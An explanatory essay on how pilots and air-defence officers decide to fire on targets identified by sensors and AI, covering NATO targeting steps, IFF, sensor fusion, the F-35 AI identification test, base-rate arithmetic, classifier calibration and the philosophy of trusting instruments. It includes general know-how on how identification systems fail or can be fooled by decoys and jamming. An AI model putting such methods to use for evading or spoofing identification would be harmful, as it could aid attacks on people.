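# Human judgment and machine targeting signals when an AI-enabled weapon is fired

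## What happens between a sensor's first detection and the decision to fire?

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, choose a suitable weapon and carry out the attack. The trigger pull is the last human act in that process that releases the weapon, such as pulling a trigger, pressing a cockpit switch or tapping an approval screen. The operator is the person who performs that act, for example a pilot, a member of a drone crew or an air-defence officer on a ship.

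Operators of modern weapons often cannot see what they are firing at. The target may be under cloud, over the horizon or, in air combat, beyond visual range, which is too far away for the pilot to identify it by eye. The operator has a report instead. A radar detects an echo, or an infrared sensor detects a patch of heat, and a computer opens a track, a running record of one object's estimated position, speed and identity. If several sensors detect the same object, sensor fusion software combines their readings into one track with one label. Other people add what they know from intelligence files, radio traffic or video.

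Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional arms since 2014, and they disagree about how much of this work a machine may do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations want a ban on such weapons. The United States does not support one. Its policy requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase American officials describe as deliberately flexible. Both sides tend to assume that the people who fire today's weapons already exercise the control that autonomy might take away.

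Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who interviewed and talked with more than fifty military practitioners, tested that assumption against an ordinary bombing mission. Ekelhof's example, in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), illustrates routine practice and does not record a particular attack. An F-16 fighter takes off on a cloudy night in heavy rain to strike a military compound. It carries Joint Direct Attack Munitions (JDAMs), bombs that steer themselves by satellite signals to given coordinates.

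### Before take-off

A large staff has already worked on the compound by the time the pilot hears of it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes this process in NATO, whose doctrine divides targeting into six phases, with the flight in the fifth.

The alliance's political council first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Analysts then study how the enemy's forces and installations depend on one another, which can take many months, and pick out the places where an attack would have the effect the commander wants. Suppose the compound is one of them. Intelligence staff vet it by checking that the information behind the file is correct and that the enemy uses the compound as the file describes. The next step, validation, is to decide whether striking the compound serves the commander's objectives, whether the law of armed conflict and the rules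 of engagement permit it, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would follow if nobody attacked it. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and against whom its forces may use force, and they can be stricter than the law.

Other specialists work out which weapons to use and how many, and estimate the collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians, civilian property or the environment. Ekelhof stresses that this is only an estimate. The commander uses it to judge proportionality, the legal question of whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Legal advisers and other staff present the target to a board, and the commander approves it, rejects it or suspends it for lack of intelligence. Ekelhof writes that intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, because so much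 of it is desk work.

The pilot receives a condensed version, the target package. It typically contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. For this mission, the planners have judged the risk to civilians low, provided the crew follows their precautions.

### The six steps in the air

Western air forces break the execution of a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

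The "find" step here amounts to navigation rather than a search, because analysts found the compound long before. The aircraft's systems hold the preprogrammed coordinates, and the pilot flies towards the weapon's envelope, the area from which the bomb can effectively reach its target.

To fix a target is to turn sensors on it and obtain positive identification, the level of certainty about what it is that the rules demand before an attack. In this weather the pilot will typically not confirm the compound by eye, and the JDAM can be used without visual confirmation. The pilot relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the headquarters' earlier validation of the target. Doctrine leaves some room for disagreement about who positively identifies the target, and when. In a reservation to NATO's joint targeting doctrine (2016), Italy held that only unplanned targets must always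 be identified during mission execution, as part of the fix step. On that reading, identification of a planned target can be complete before the mission begins.

Tracking keeps information about a target current and the identification attached to the right object, which matters a great deal when the target is a moving vehicle. A compound doesn't move, so the pilot keeps flying towards the envelope.

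The step that doctrine calls "target" covers whether law and policy allow the attack, what harm it may do to civilians and what risk it carries for friendly forces. On this sortie, intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already answered these questions, so the pilot does not need to actively deliberate about the law. Either before take-off or on the way, the pilot enters into the aircraft the coordinates and the course, angle and velocity at which the bomb should strike.

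The pilot may nevertheless have the authority to strike, even when other people have the knowledge of the target. For planned missions, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, normally gives engagement authority at the tactical level to the weapon's operator, who must follow the rules of engagement and the special instructions issued with the day's orders. Ekelhof likewise reports that when the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low, commanders often let the pilot release weapons without asking again for approval, even if the pilot cannot see the target. When the risk is greater, commanders may keep the decision at a higher level.

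Once the aircraft is inside the envelope, the engage step begins. A computer indicates the best moment for release. (Ekelhof places this computer in the bomb at one point and in the aircraft at another, but the effect is the same for the pilot.) The pilot then presses the release switch, which aircrew call "pickling". The pilot does not aim in the older sense, by pointing the aircraft at the compound or holding a laser beam on it. After release, the JDAM uses satellite signals to work out its position and steers to the coordinates it was given. If those coordinates are wrong, the bomb will hit the wrong place even if it steers accurately.

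The same lack of visibility limits assessment after the attack. A full battle damage assessment covers what the attack achieved, but with little access to the area and no clear view, assessors can often complete only a bomb hit assessment. Others may have to supplement the pilot's report with later intelligence. Harm to civilians can be especially hard to detect from the air and may require investigators on the ground. A pilot may land without knowing whether the file described the compound correctly.

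Ekelhof observes that the pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any of the six steps. The pilot's confidence that the strike is lawful rests largely on trust in the superiors who checked the target, the computer that times the release and the guidance system that steers the bomb down.

### Targets that appear during a mission

The compound was a deliberate target, meaning that planners knew about it early enough to schedule it. American planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead. They assign missions in an air tasking order, which usually covers 24 hours. Staffs commonly work on about five orders at once, from one still at the strategy stage to one already flown and being assessed.

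Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late for that schedule, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter for half an hour. The same law and rules of engagement apply, and the steps are largely the same, but the staff has far less time for them. In an intermediate case, planners may watch a building that is not yet a target and prepare a mission against it, to be flown only if a certain person or piece of equipment arrives.

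On a dynamic mission, the pilot's briefing may consist of little more than the coordinates of an area and the hours during which to fly there. When a target emerges, controllers pass on only the information the pilot needs to hit it. Ekelhof notes that the pilot may then not know what type of target it is or why anyone wants it attacked. Controllers have reason to be brief because the target may be about to move, but the pilot can therefore be told least when the staff has had the least time to check the target. The U.S. Air Force warns its own planners of a related risk, that people absorbed in daily operations can lose sight of the commander's purpose and slip into "blind target servicing".

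Self-defence shortens the process between detection and firing even further. Ekelhof leaves it out of the analysis because no elaborate targeting process precedes the shot. Systems such as the Phalanx gun on warships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage an incoming threat automatically.

### How much of the work a machine may do

Whether those defensive systems count as autonomous weapons depends on the definition, and no definition has international agreement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that people routinely conflate the existing labels. The American definitions are the most widely cited starting point. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it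 on, it can select targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition also covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can watch and stop.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those selected, determine when to fire and home in on them, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The Department defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a weapon released to attack any aircraft of a given model that it meets would be autonomous, because a model is not a specific group.

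Ekelhof's sortie fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Nobody would call the JDAM an autonomous weapon, since people chose the compound. But those people were in a headquarters, and the directive's "operator" is the person who operates the platform or weapon, who in this case received a target that others had already chosen.

The definitions may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine without publishing the new version. Reporters reviewed the revised text for Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). The text describes humans initiating actions in current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told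 Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Software can also influence an attack without being part of a weapon. Militaries have long used programs to calculate a bomb's likely effect or estimate collateral damage. AI decision-support systems go further by finding, ranking or recommending targets for a person to approve. Because a person approves each target, the weapon used need not be autonomous.

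### Three situations at the trigger

An operator may decide to fire based on what he or she sees. For example, a pilot in daylight may recognise a column of tanks, or a drone crew may watch a vehicle on infrared video. Even if the operator has only a poor camera image, he or she can compare it with the briefing and hold fire if the two do not match.

By contrast, an air-defence officer firing on a machine-made track looks at a symbol on a display, with a speed, a height and a label such as "hostile" beside it. Software has already turned the raw signals into an object and assigned it an identity. The officer can question the label, but usually only by consulting other instruments or other people. Ekelhof's pilot is in a similar position, except that the compound's identity comes from a file that people compiled rather than from a live track.

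When software nominates a target, it picks one object or person out of many, and the operator accepts or refuses the proposal. This gives software a larger role than when it only reports a track and a person decides whether the object is something to attack. Some experimental unmanned combat aircraft reportedly nominate targets, identifying a threat and sending the data back to a human for verification before any engagement.

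All three cases end with the same small movement of the hand, and people disagree about what it amounts to even in the relatively simple case of the F-16. Article 36, a campaign organisation, holds that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of what one is doing, is not human control in any real sense. One can answer that a properly briefed pilot releases a known weapon against a known target and expects a particular effect. Ekelhof prefers to ask how control is distributed across the whole military organisation. That still leaves open what the operator's own judgment adds to what other people and machines have already decided.

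## What can a pilot know about a target that only sensors can detect?

For most of the history of air combat, pilots identified other aircraft by sight. Radar-guided missiles let them fire much sooner. In the 1960s, American F-4 Phantom fighters carried the AIM-7 Sparrow, which could reach a target more than ten miles away, at night or through cloud. Over Vietnam, however, the rules often required F-4 crews to identify a target by eye before firing.

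Aviators aboard the aircraft carrier Midway heard about this requirement on their way to the war in 1965, and one of them, Batson, recalled that the crews were aghast. An account of the briefing on the history website HistoryNet calls the rule prudent, since several American services were flying in the same sky, but adds that it nullified several of the Phantom's strengths. According to a complaint in *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*, American crews could detect a MiG at 30 to 35 miles but lost that advantage when they had to fly close enough to look at it.

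Controllers could sometimes clear a crew to fire before the crew saw the target. This Day in Aviation recounts an engagement in which an F-4 crew picked up a MiG on radar at about 60 miles. Red Crown, an American radar ship directing the crew, cleared them to fire when the MiG was 16 miles away. The pilot, Captain Howman, first saw the glow of the MiG's afterburner at 10 miles. Until then, the crew had permission to fire based on what the ship's controllers knew.

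Pilots can also misidentify aircraft by eye. In *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment quoted a reviewer who found that a Soviet Su-27 resembles the American F-14 from directly ahead or behind, and the F-16 from certain other angles. Even a pilot who identifies the type correctly may not know whose aircraft it is, because allies and enemies sometimes fly the same type.

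*Counterair Operations*, a current U.S. Air Force doctrine publication, describes electronic methods of identification as the most rapid and reliable, and reserves visual identification for situations that require it. It distinguishes three levels of identification: whether a track is friendly, enemy or neutral; what type of platform it is; and its intent. Sensors can supply direct evidence for the first two, but people must infer intent from the track's behaviour and whatever else they know about the situation.

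### From an echo to a symbol

A radar sends a short burst of radio waves and times the echo. The delay gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Successive echoes give the target's course and speed. A conventional burst lasts about a microsecond, in which radio waves travel about 300 metres, so an aircraft appears as a blob.

A track's history can still be good evidence. If a surveillance aircraft has followed an object continuously from the moment the object left an enemy airfield, few people would doubt that it is an enemy. But the radar may lose the object behind a mountain, or fail to separate it from a friendly aircraft flying close by. When the radar picks up a clear echo again, the operator can't tell from the echo where that aircraft took off.

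In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator sends a coded radio query in the direction the radar is pointing. If the other aircraft carries a compatible transponder and the query is valid, the transponder automatically sends a coded reply. The interrogator matches the reply to the direction of the radar beam, and the display marks that track as a friend. Western forces use encryption to stop an enemy from triggering or imitating replies.

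A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, although an enemy may record or guess one. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy. The transponder may have broken down or hold the wrong codes, and jamming may block the exchange. An ally may have incompatible equipment, and a small civilian aircraft may have no transponder at all. Friendly pilots may also have switched theirs off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done this over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared a query would trigger a reply and reveal them.

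The Office also concluded that in wars where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, because most aircraft in the sky are. Its failure to reply would therefore probably not justify firing.

Mode 5, the newer military standard, addresses part of this problem with a final query just before a weapon's release, which a friendly transponder can answer even in standby. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* (2014), by the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reports that many types of aircraft worked together successfully using the standard in a large exercise in 2013. However, the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems could not yet make full use of the final query. *BAE Systems' New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that BAE Systems has completed certification of a new combined interrogator and transponder, allowing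 integration into the F-16 to proceed. An aircraft with only a transponder can answer queries but cannot send them, and many American interceptors had only a transponder in the early 1990s.

To find positive evidence that a target is an enemy, a pilot needs a technique that works without the target's cooperation. One such technique uses radar waves that enter the engine's air intake, bounce off the spinning fan or compressor blades, and return with small frequency shifts characteristic of that type of engine. This works only from suitable angles, and it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. The civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport both use versions of the same engine, while F-16s do not all use the same one.

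Radars with very short pulses can separate the echoes from different parts of an aircraft. Software then compares the resulting profile with a catalogue of known types. An aircraft's profile from the side is very different from its profile head-on, so the catalogue has to cover each type from every angle. An enemy who learns which features the software uses can try to suppress or alter them.

A target may also transmit radio or radar signals. Each transmitter has characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns, which the aircraft's computer compares with a library. This method cannot work if the target is not transmitting, and it can fail if a familiar transmitter behaves in an unfamiliar way. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes such a case from F-35 patrols near Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Intelligence had reported a Russian-made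 SA-20 missile system, and Colonel Craig Andrle, who then led the fighter wing, was sure that it was there. The jet did not identify it, so people who had read the intelligence knew more about the target than the aircraft's display showed. Andrle said the SA-20's crew might have been using a mode reserved for war, which nobody had recorded before. The F-35 did flag the unknown signal, and specialists used the recording to update the library.

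Other aircraft, ships and ground stations send their tracks over data links. Two F-16s with infrared sensors can exchange tracks and work out a target's distance almost at once without transmitting radar signals (D'Urso, 2026, *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Legion IRST Networking with Pod-to-Pod Data Link*). But the tracks of friendly and enemy fighters can merge at very close range, as TWZ's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* noted in 2024. In the 2013 exercise, some systems that had confirmed a friend through Mode 5 could not pass the identification on directly, because units had different versions of the message software. A pilot could therefore have seen an unidentified track where someone else's display showed a friend.

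Sensor fusion combines all this information. SLDinfo's *The F-35 as an Integrated Fighter Aircraft* lists two data links and five onboard systems that feed it on the F-35, including the radar, infrared cameras and a receiver for enemy signals. The software must decide which detections belong to the same object before it can combine their positions and their evidence about identity. If it matches detections incorrectly, it assigns good evidence to the wrong track.

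Developers have found it hard to match sensor data to the right target. Earlier in the F-35's development, pilots reported that the radar and the targeting camera would detect one aircraft and the display would show two. Some switched off sensors to make the extra target disappear, a workaround that DOT&E called "unacceptable for combat", according to POGO's *F-35 Continues to Stumble*. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, states that the most informative evidence, such as an image, tends to arrive rarely or late. If tracks have had gaps or run close together in the meantime, it may be unclear which one the image belongs to.

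The pilot sees a target's identification as a symbol on a screen or helmet visor, and the same symbol can be based on very different evidence. A "hostile" label may come from a distinctive engine signature or from a rule about location. Air defenders sometimes set aside a zone where no friendly aircraft may fly and treat anything that enters as hostile. They may also extend the label from one aircraft to others flying in formation with it. If the same label arrives from three friendly aircraft, all three may be repeating a single original identification.

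### The F-35 test of February 2026

Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the F-35, announced on 23 February that it had flight-tested an AI model as part of the aircraft's fusion system. The test, Project Overwatch, took place at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to the company, the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and showed the pilot an independent identification, the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight.

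*Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (Breaking Defense, 2026) explains that "emitters" normally means radars and radio transmitters. The model therefore worked on the kind of evidence that had failed in the SA-20 case, and the company did not describe it recognizing aircraft by shape or heat. A new signal is often ambiguous because it may come from a new weapon or from a known radar in a different mode. The F-35 currently relies on a library that Air Force specialists update from recordings. Updates can take months for older aircraft and hours for a growing number of newer systems.

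A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw information from both the existing identification system and the new one. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot would review the result and remain entirely responsible for the final decision. Lockheed Martin paid for the project from its own research funds rather than under an Air Force contract.

The company reported that the pilot had better situational awareness and made decisions faster, but gave no figures for either. It did not publish how many emitters the model met, how often it identified them correctly, or how it responded to emitters it had not been trained on. It also did not disclose whether the pilot saw a confidence score, whether anyone tried to jam or deceive the system, or which system was right when the two disagreed. Retraining took minutes, but Trevithick notes that the time needed to obtain the data and return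 the update to the aircraft is unknown. The announcement is good evidence that such a model can run on a fighter's own computers in flight, but it gives a pilot no basis for deciding how far to trust an identification.

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that, in later tests in 2026, an AI agent flew 27 intercepts over eight flights in a modified F-16, the X-62A, using an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet. In a mock dogfight in 2023, the same aircraft had relied on its opponent to send its position over a data link, so using an onboard sensor was an advance. But everyone involved knew that the target was a T-38, so the agent had to fly to it but did not have to identify it.

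### How often a "hostile" label is right

Even if Lockheed Martin had published an accuracy figure of 95 per cent, a pilot would still need to know how many of the tracks in the area were hostile.

In a hypothetical case, 10 of 200 tracks are hostile. A classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the others as hostile. On average, it marks 9.5 hostile tracks and 9.5 non-hostile tracks as "hostile". A pilot who looks at a track with that label therefore has an even chance of looking at an enemy, although the classifier has met its stated accuracy.

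The same calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds. Before any label appears, the odds that a given track is hostile are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. The classifier is 19 times as likely to label a hostile track "hostile" as it is to label any other track that way (0.95 divided by 0.05). By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, one multiplies the starting odds by this ratio:

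1/19 × 19 = 1, or even odds.

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent, a second "hostile" label multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 19 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent. Both sensors will label about 9 of the hostile tracks as hostile, along with, on average, about 0.5 of the non-hostile ones. If the pilot waits for both sensors to agree, nearly one hostile track in ten will be missed, compared with one in twenty when using a single sensor. If the second sensor contradicts the first, the odds return to 1 to 19, where they were before either sensor reported.

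If the second sensor errs in exactly the same cases as the first, it labels the same 19 tracks, and half of those labels are still wrong. Two radars that both recognise engines could fail this way, since both may confuse a 757 with a C-17. Real sensors usually fall between this case and full independence. Suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms and still catches 95 per cent of the hostile tracks the first one caught. A track that both sensors label hostile then has about a 66 per cent chance of being hostile, even if the second sensor's overall error rates have not changed.

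In the F-35 test, the pilot saw two identifications side by side. Lockheed Martin called the AI's identification independent, apparently meaning that the model produced it separately. But if both systems started from the same intercepted signals, a deceptive transmission could mislead both. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between, say, a signal receiver and a radar that measures engine blades. Someone would have to count how often the two systems make the same mistake to find out how much weaker.

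The example also shows what IFF contributes even though it can only confirm friends. Suppose 150 of the 190 non-hostile aircraft give valid replies and no enemy imitates one. That leaves 50 tracks, 10 of them hostile. A missing reply therefore raises the probability that a track is hostile from 5 to 20 per cent, but four in five silent tracks are still not enemies. If the classifier examines only these 50, it will on average label 9.5 tracks as hostile correctly and 2 wrongly. Its "hostile" label will be right about 83 per cent of the time, although the classifier itself has not improved.

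A pilot rarely knows the true number of enemies in the area. Intelligence may suggest that nearly everything in one sector is hostile, or that an airliner crosses it every few minutes. Such information can change how likely a label is to be correct as much as a better sensor would, but the symbol on the screen may never reflect it.

### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

Many classifiers produce a confidence score along with a label. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. Of the tracks it rates 90 per cent likely to be hostile, 90 per cent should be hostile, and the same should hold for every other score. In symbols, P(hostile | score = s) = s.

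A classifier can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell hostile tracks from the others. Because 10 of the 200 tracks are hostile, a program that gave every track a 5 per cent probability of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a pilot identify the 10. A useful classifier has to give hostile tracks higher probabilities than the others, and those probabilities have to match how often such tracks are actually hostile.

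Calibration established on one set of test cases can fail when the cases change. The simplest change is in the proportion of enemies. If testers use 100 hostile tracks and 100 others, the classifier from the example will be right in 95 of every 100 "hostile" labels, and a score of 95 per cent will look justified. On the patrol with 10 hostile tracks in 200, labels with the same score will be right half the time. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new proportion. A target absent from both training and testing is a harder problem, because the classifier has no correct label to give it.

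*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of research on identifying targets in radar images, lists new target types, unfamiliar viewing conditions and electronic jamming among the problems a recogniser must handle. The standard test is much easier. It uses radar images of ten types of military vehicle, with training images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test images from 15 degrees, according to *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025). Harder versions use test images from 30 or 45 degrees.

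*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measured how such differences affect accuracy, which fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees between the training and test angles, and faster at steep angles. When the researchers left some vehicles out of the reference library, the classifier confidently identified them as other vehicles that were in it, rather than reporting low confidence or an "unknown" label. A pilot who had learned to distrust only low scores would have had no warning of the error.

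Better software does not necessarily remove this error. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested image classifiers on aircraft variants that were missing from their training data. When the researchers replaced an older image model with a stronger one, accuracy on familiar aircraft rose from 10 to 50 per cent. But in high-confidence cases, the rate at which the classifier accepted unfamiliar aircraft as known types also rose, from 48 to 87 per cent. The stronger model had learned more of the features that aircraft share, and a new variant has most of those features in common with an old one. The test used images rather than radar tracks, so its figures do not apply to a fighter's sensors, but the same difficulty probably arises there because a new military aircraft may well resemble an earlier one.

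Other researchers have had more success in training classifiers to reject unfamiliar types. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) reports about 95 per cent accuracy in recognising drones by their radio signals, and about 96 per cent when the test included unknown types. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applied the idea to radar profiles of aircraft under jamming. It treated nine types as known and three as unknown, and identified the known types correctly 96 per cent of the time. Its score for separating known from unknown types was 0.905, which means it would rank about one in ten random pairs of a known and an unknown aircraft the wrong way round.

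These results weaken any claim that a classifier must mistake the unfamiliar for the familiar. But the aircraft data came from simulation, and the researchers chose both the jamming and the three unknown types. In a war, an enemy will choose them, partly to defeat the classifier. A decoy is the extreme case, because its designers try to reproduce the features that the software uses, so a high confidence score may only mean that they succeeded. A second sensor helps if the decoy copies a radar echo but not, for example, the heat of an engine, though it helps much less if the designers planned for both.

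Rapid retraining of the kind Lockheed Martin demonstrated could shorten the time a new signal remains unfamiliar. Someone still has to label the signal correctly, and the confidence scores of a model changed overnight may be less reliable than those of the previous version. Good training examples are also scarce because countries hide what their aircraft can do, according to a 2025 report on military AI cited in Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026).

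Independent testing might show pilots the targets, viewing angles and kinds of jamming for which a score has proved reliable. But in *F-35*, its report for fiscal year 2025, the testing office DOT&E doubted that the operational test team could adequately test the new capabilities in the F-35's current upgrade, because too few of the team's aircraft had the necessary hardware and instruments.

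## Can a pilot vouch for what the sensors report?

To vouch for a claim is to stand behind it as true and to accept that others may demand an answer for it. A pilot who fires at a track marked "hostile" seems to vouch for something, but it could be any of four claims:

- The object is an enemy.
- The system has labelled the object an enemy.
- The system is reliable in these conditions.
- People have made the checks that the rules require.

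Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a well-tested system labels an airliner "hostile" after the crew has completed every required check, everything on the list is true except that the object is an enemy. A faulty system may also label a real enemy correctly by luck.

The pilot has better evidence for some of the four claims than for others. The pilot can read the label on the display. He or she also knows which checks he or she made, such as sending an IFF query, but relies on other people's word for those made at headquarters. From training, briefings and experience, the pilot has some idea of how reliable the system is, though manufacturers and testing offices hold most of the test results. The pilot has little separate evidence that the object is an enemy, and has to infer it from the other three claims and from intelligence about who is flying in the area. That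 inference can be weak even when the other three claims are true, especially where enemies are rare.

### The case against vouching

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A person can vouch for a claim only if he or she has grounds for it and can assess them.
2. Grounds for believing that a distant object is an enemy must come either from perceiving the object or from checking the inference that leads from the sensor signals to the label.
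3. The pilot cannot perceive the object.
4. The pilot cannot check the inference.
5. Therefore the pilot cannot vouch for the claim that the object is an enemy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Work on computer simulation supports the premise about checking the inference. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters to whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

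In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) divide this failure into two parts. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too quickly. Or the person may have access but be unable to check them all in a finite time. Both problems arise in a cockpit. The pilot does not see most of the intermediate results of sensor fusion, and would not have time to check them before firing even if the aircraft displayed them all.

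Whether an inference is opaque depends on who is trying to check it and when, so a later check by someone else does not help the pilot. When an F-35 failed to recognise a Russian-made missile system, the pilot had only the display to go on, although specialists on the ground could study the recorded signal at leisure.

Better engineering might remove some of the opacity. Durán and Formanek discuss the critic Julian Newman, who regards opacity as a symptom of bad software practice and argues that modular, well-designed programs let their makers find and correct errors. They reply that good design also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide lower-level details from people working at a higher level. Machine learning makes Newman's position harder to defend. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish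 systems that are too large for a given user to examine from systems that nobody, including the developers, can understand. They argue that nearly all models trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways, because training determines much of their internal structure without human oversight.

The sceptic is therefore probably right that the pilot cannot check how an AI model reached its label. The premises about what counts as adequate grounds are easier to dispute.

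### Altimeters and microscopes

A pilot flying in cloud reads 3,000 feet on the altimeter and reports that height to a controller without hesitation. The altimeter measures air pressure, which falls with height, and the pilot adjusts it using a local pressure reading sent by radio. The pilot cannot see the ground and has not inspected the mechanism. Instructors still teach pilots to trust their instruments over their sense of balance, which is easily fooled in cloud. If people could vouch only for what they had perceived or inferred through steps they had checked, the pilot could not vouch for the aircraft's height.

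The philosopher Ian Hacking argues in *Microscopes* that people need theory to build an instrument but not to use one. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Before the 1870s nobody properly understood how a microscope formed its image, yet people rightly believed much of what they saw through one. Users learn by practice to tell a real structure from an artefact, a feature that the instrument or the preparation of the specimen produced.

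Hacking's main example concerns small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove they were artefacts. Skaer placed slices of platelet on a tiny grid with lettered squares, photographed them with the electron microscope, and examined the same squares under a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement, and within five minutes of examining the results Skaer knew he had been wrong. Electron transmission and fluorescence are unrelated physical processes, and Hacking thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern again and again.

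A pilot can reason in the same way when radar and an infrared camera both detect something in the same place. Their agreement is strong evidence that an object is there, but much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because an allied fighter also reflects radio waves and gives off heat. An enemy can also use decoys, a problem microscopists don't face with cells. Hacking's microscopists can also interfere with what they see, for example by injecting fluid into part of a cell and watching the result. A pilot can send an IFF query, or turn and see whether the other aircraft follows, but can try few other experiments.

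The altimeter comparison has a similar limit. An altimeter reports a quantity that depends on pressure in a simple and well-understood way, whereas a "hostile" label assigns an object to a class, and no single physical quantity separates enemies from everyone else. A pilot can also check the altimeter at every landing against the known height of the runway, but seldom gets such a clear answer about a distant aircraft. The comparison shows that people can vouch for some things they have neither perceived nor worked out, but not that a "hostile" label is one of them.

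### Knowledge that depends on other people

People learn most of what they know about the wider world from others. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that relying on others in this way is often rational. If a person has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, that person also has good reasons to believe the claim. This holds even if the person could not carry out the expert's inquiry, judge its quality or understand it.

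Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that either individuals can know things "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the team knows the result, and each member is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know".

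The same structure can exist in an air operation. One controller knows that an object took off from an enemy airfield. A planner knows that no friendly or civilian aircraft is in the sector. An officer who has both pieces of information concludes that the object is an enemy and tells the pilot. The pilot has not seen the evidence but can say "we know it is hostile", because someone in the chain has it and understands why it supports the conclusion.

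Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. An AI label may not meet this condition. The model has converted sensor signals into a label, but perhaps no person has examined those signals or concluded anything from them. Engineers may have excellent evidence that the model's labels are usually correct, but that is a different claim from the one the pilot needs. Humphreys also warns against treating computation as just another division of labour. He sees parallels with teams in which no one understands the whole, but says that the opacity of computation has very different sources.

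The F-35's existing signal library is closer to Hardwig's physicists, because a match passes on what specialists had already established about the transmitter. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) quotes a related point by Elizabeth Fricker about airports. A passenger who learns that a machine is announcing the departure times still has grounds for believing them, because the announcement relays what somebody knows. A learned model that labels an ambiguous signal goes beyond what anyone has established, though it draws on examples that people labelled.

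### Whether an instrument's reading is like a person's word

Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a report. One tradition, which goes back to David Hume, holds that we need reason from experience to think that reports of that kind are usually true. On this view, a pilot needs evidence that labels like this one tend to be correct. A rival tradition, associated with Thomas Reid, holds that we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason for doubt. But this view concerns honest and competent speakers, and it is unclear whether the same default trust should extend to a machine's label.

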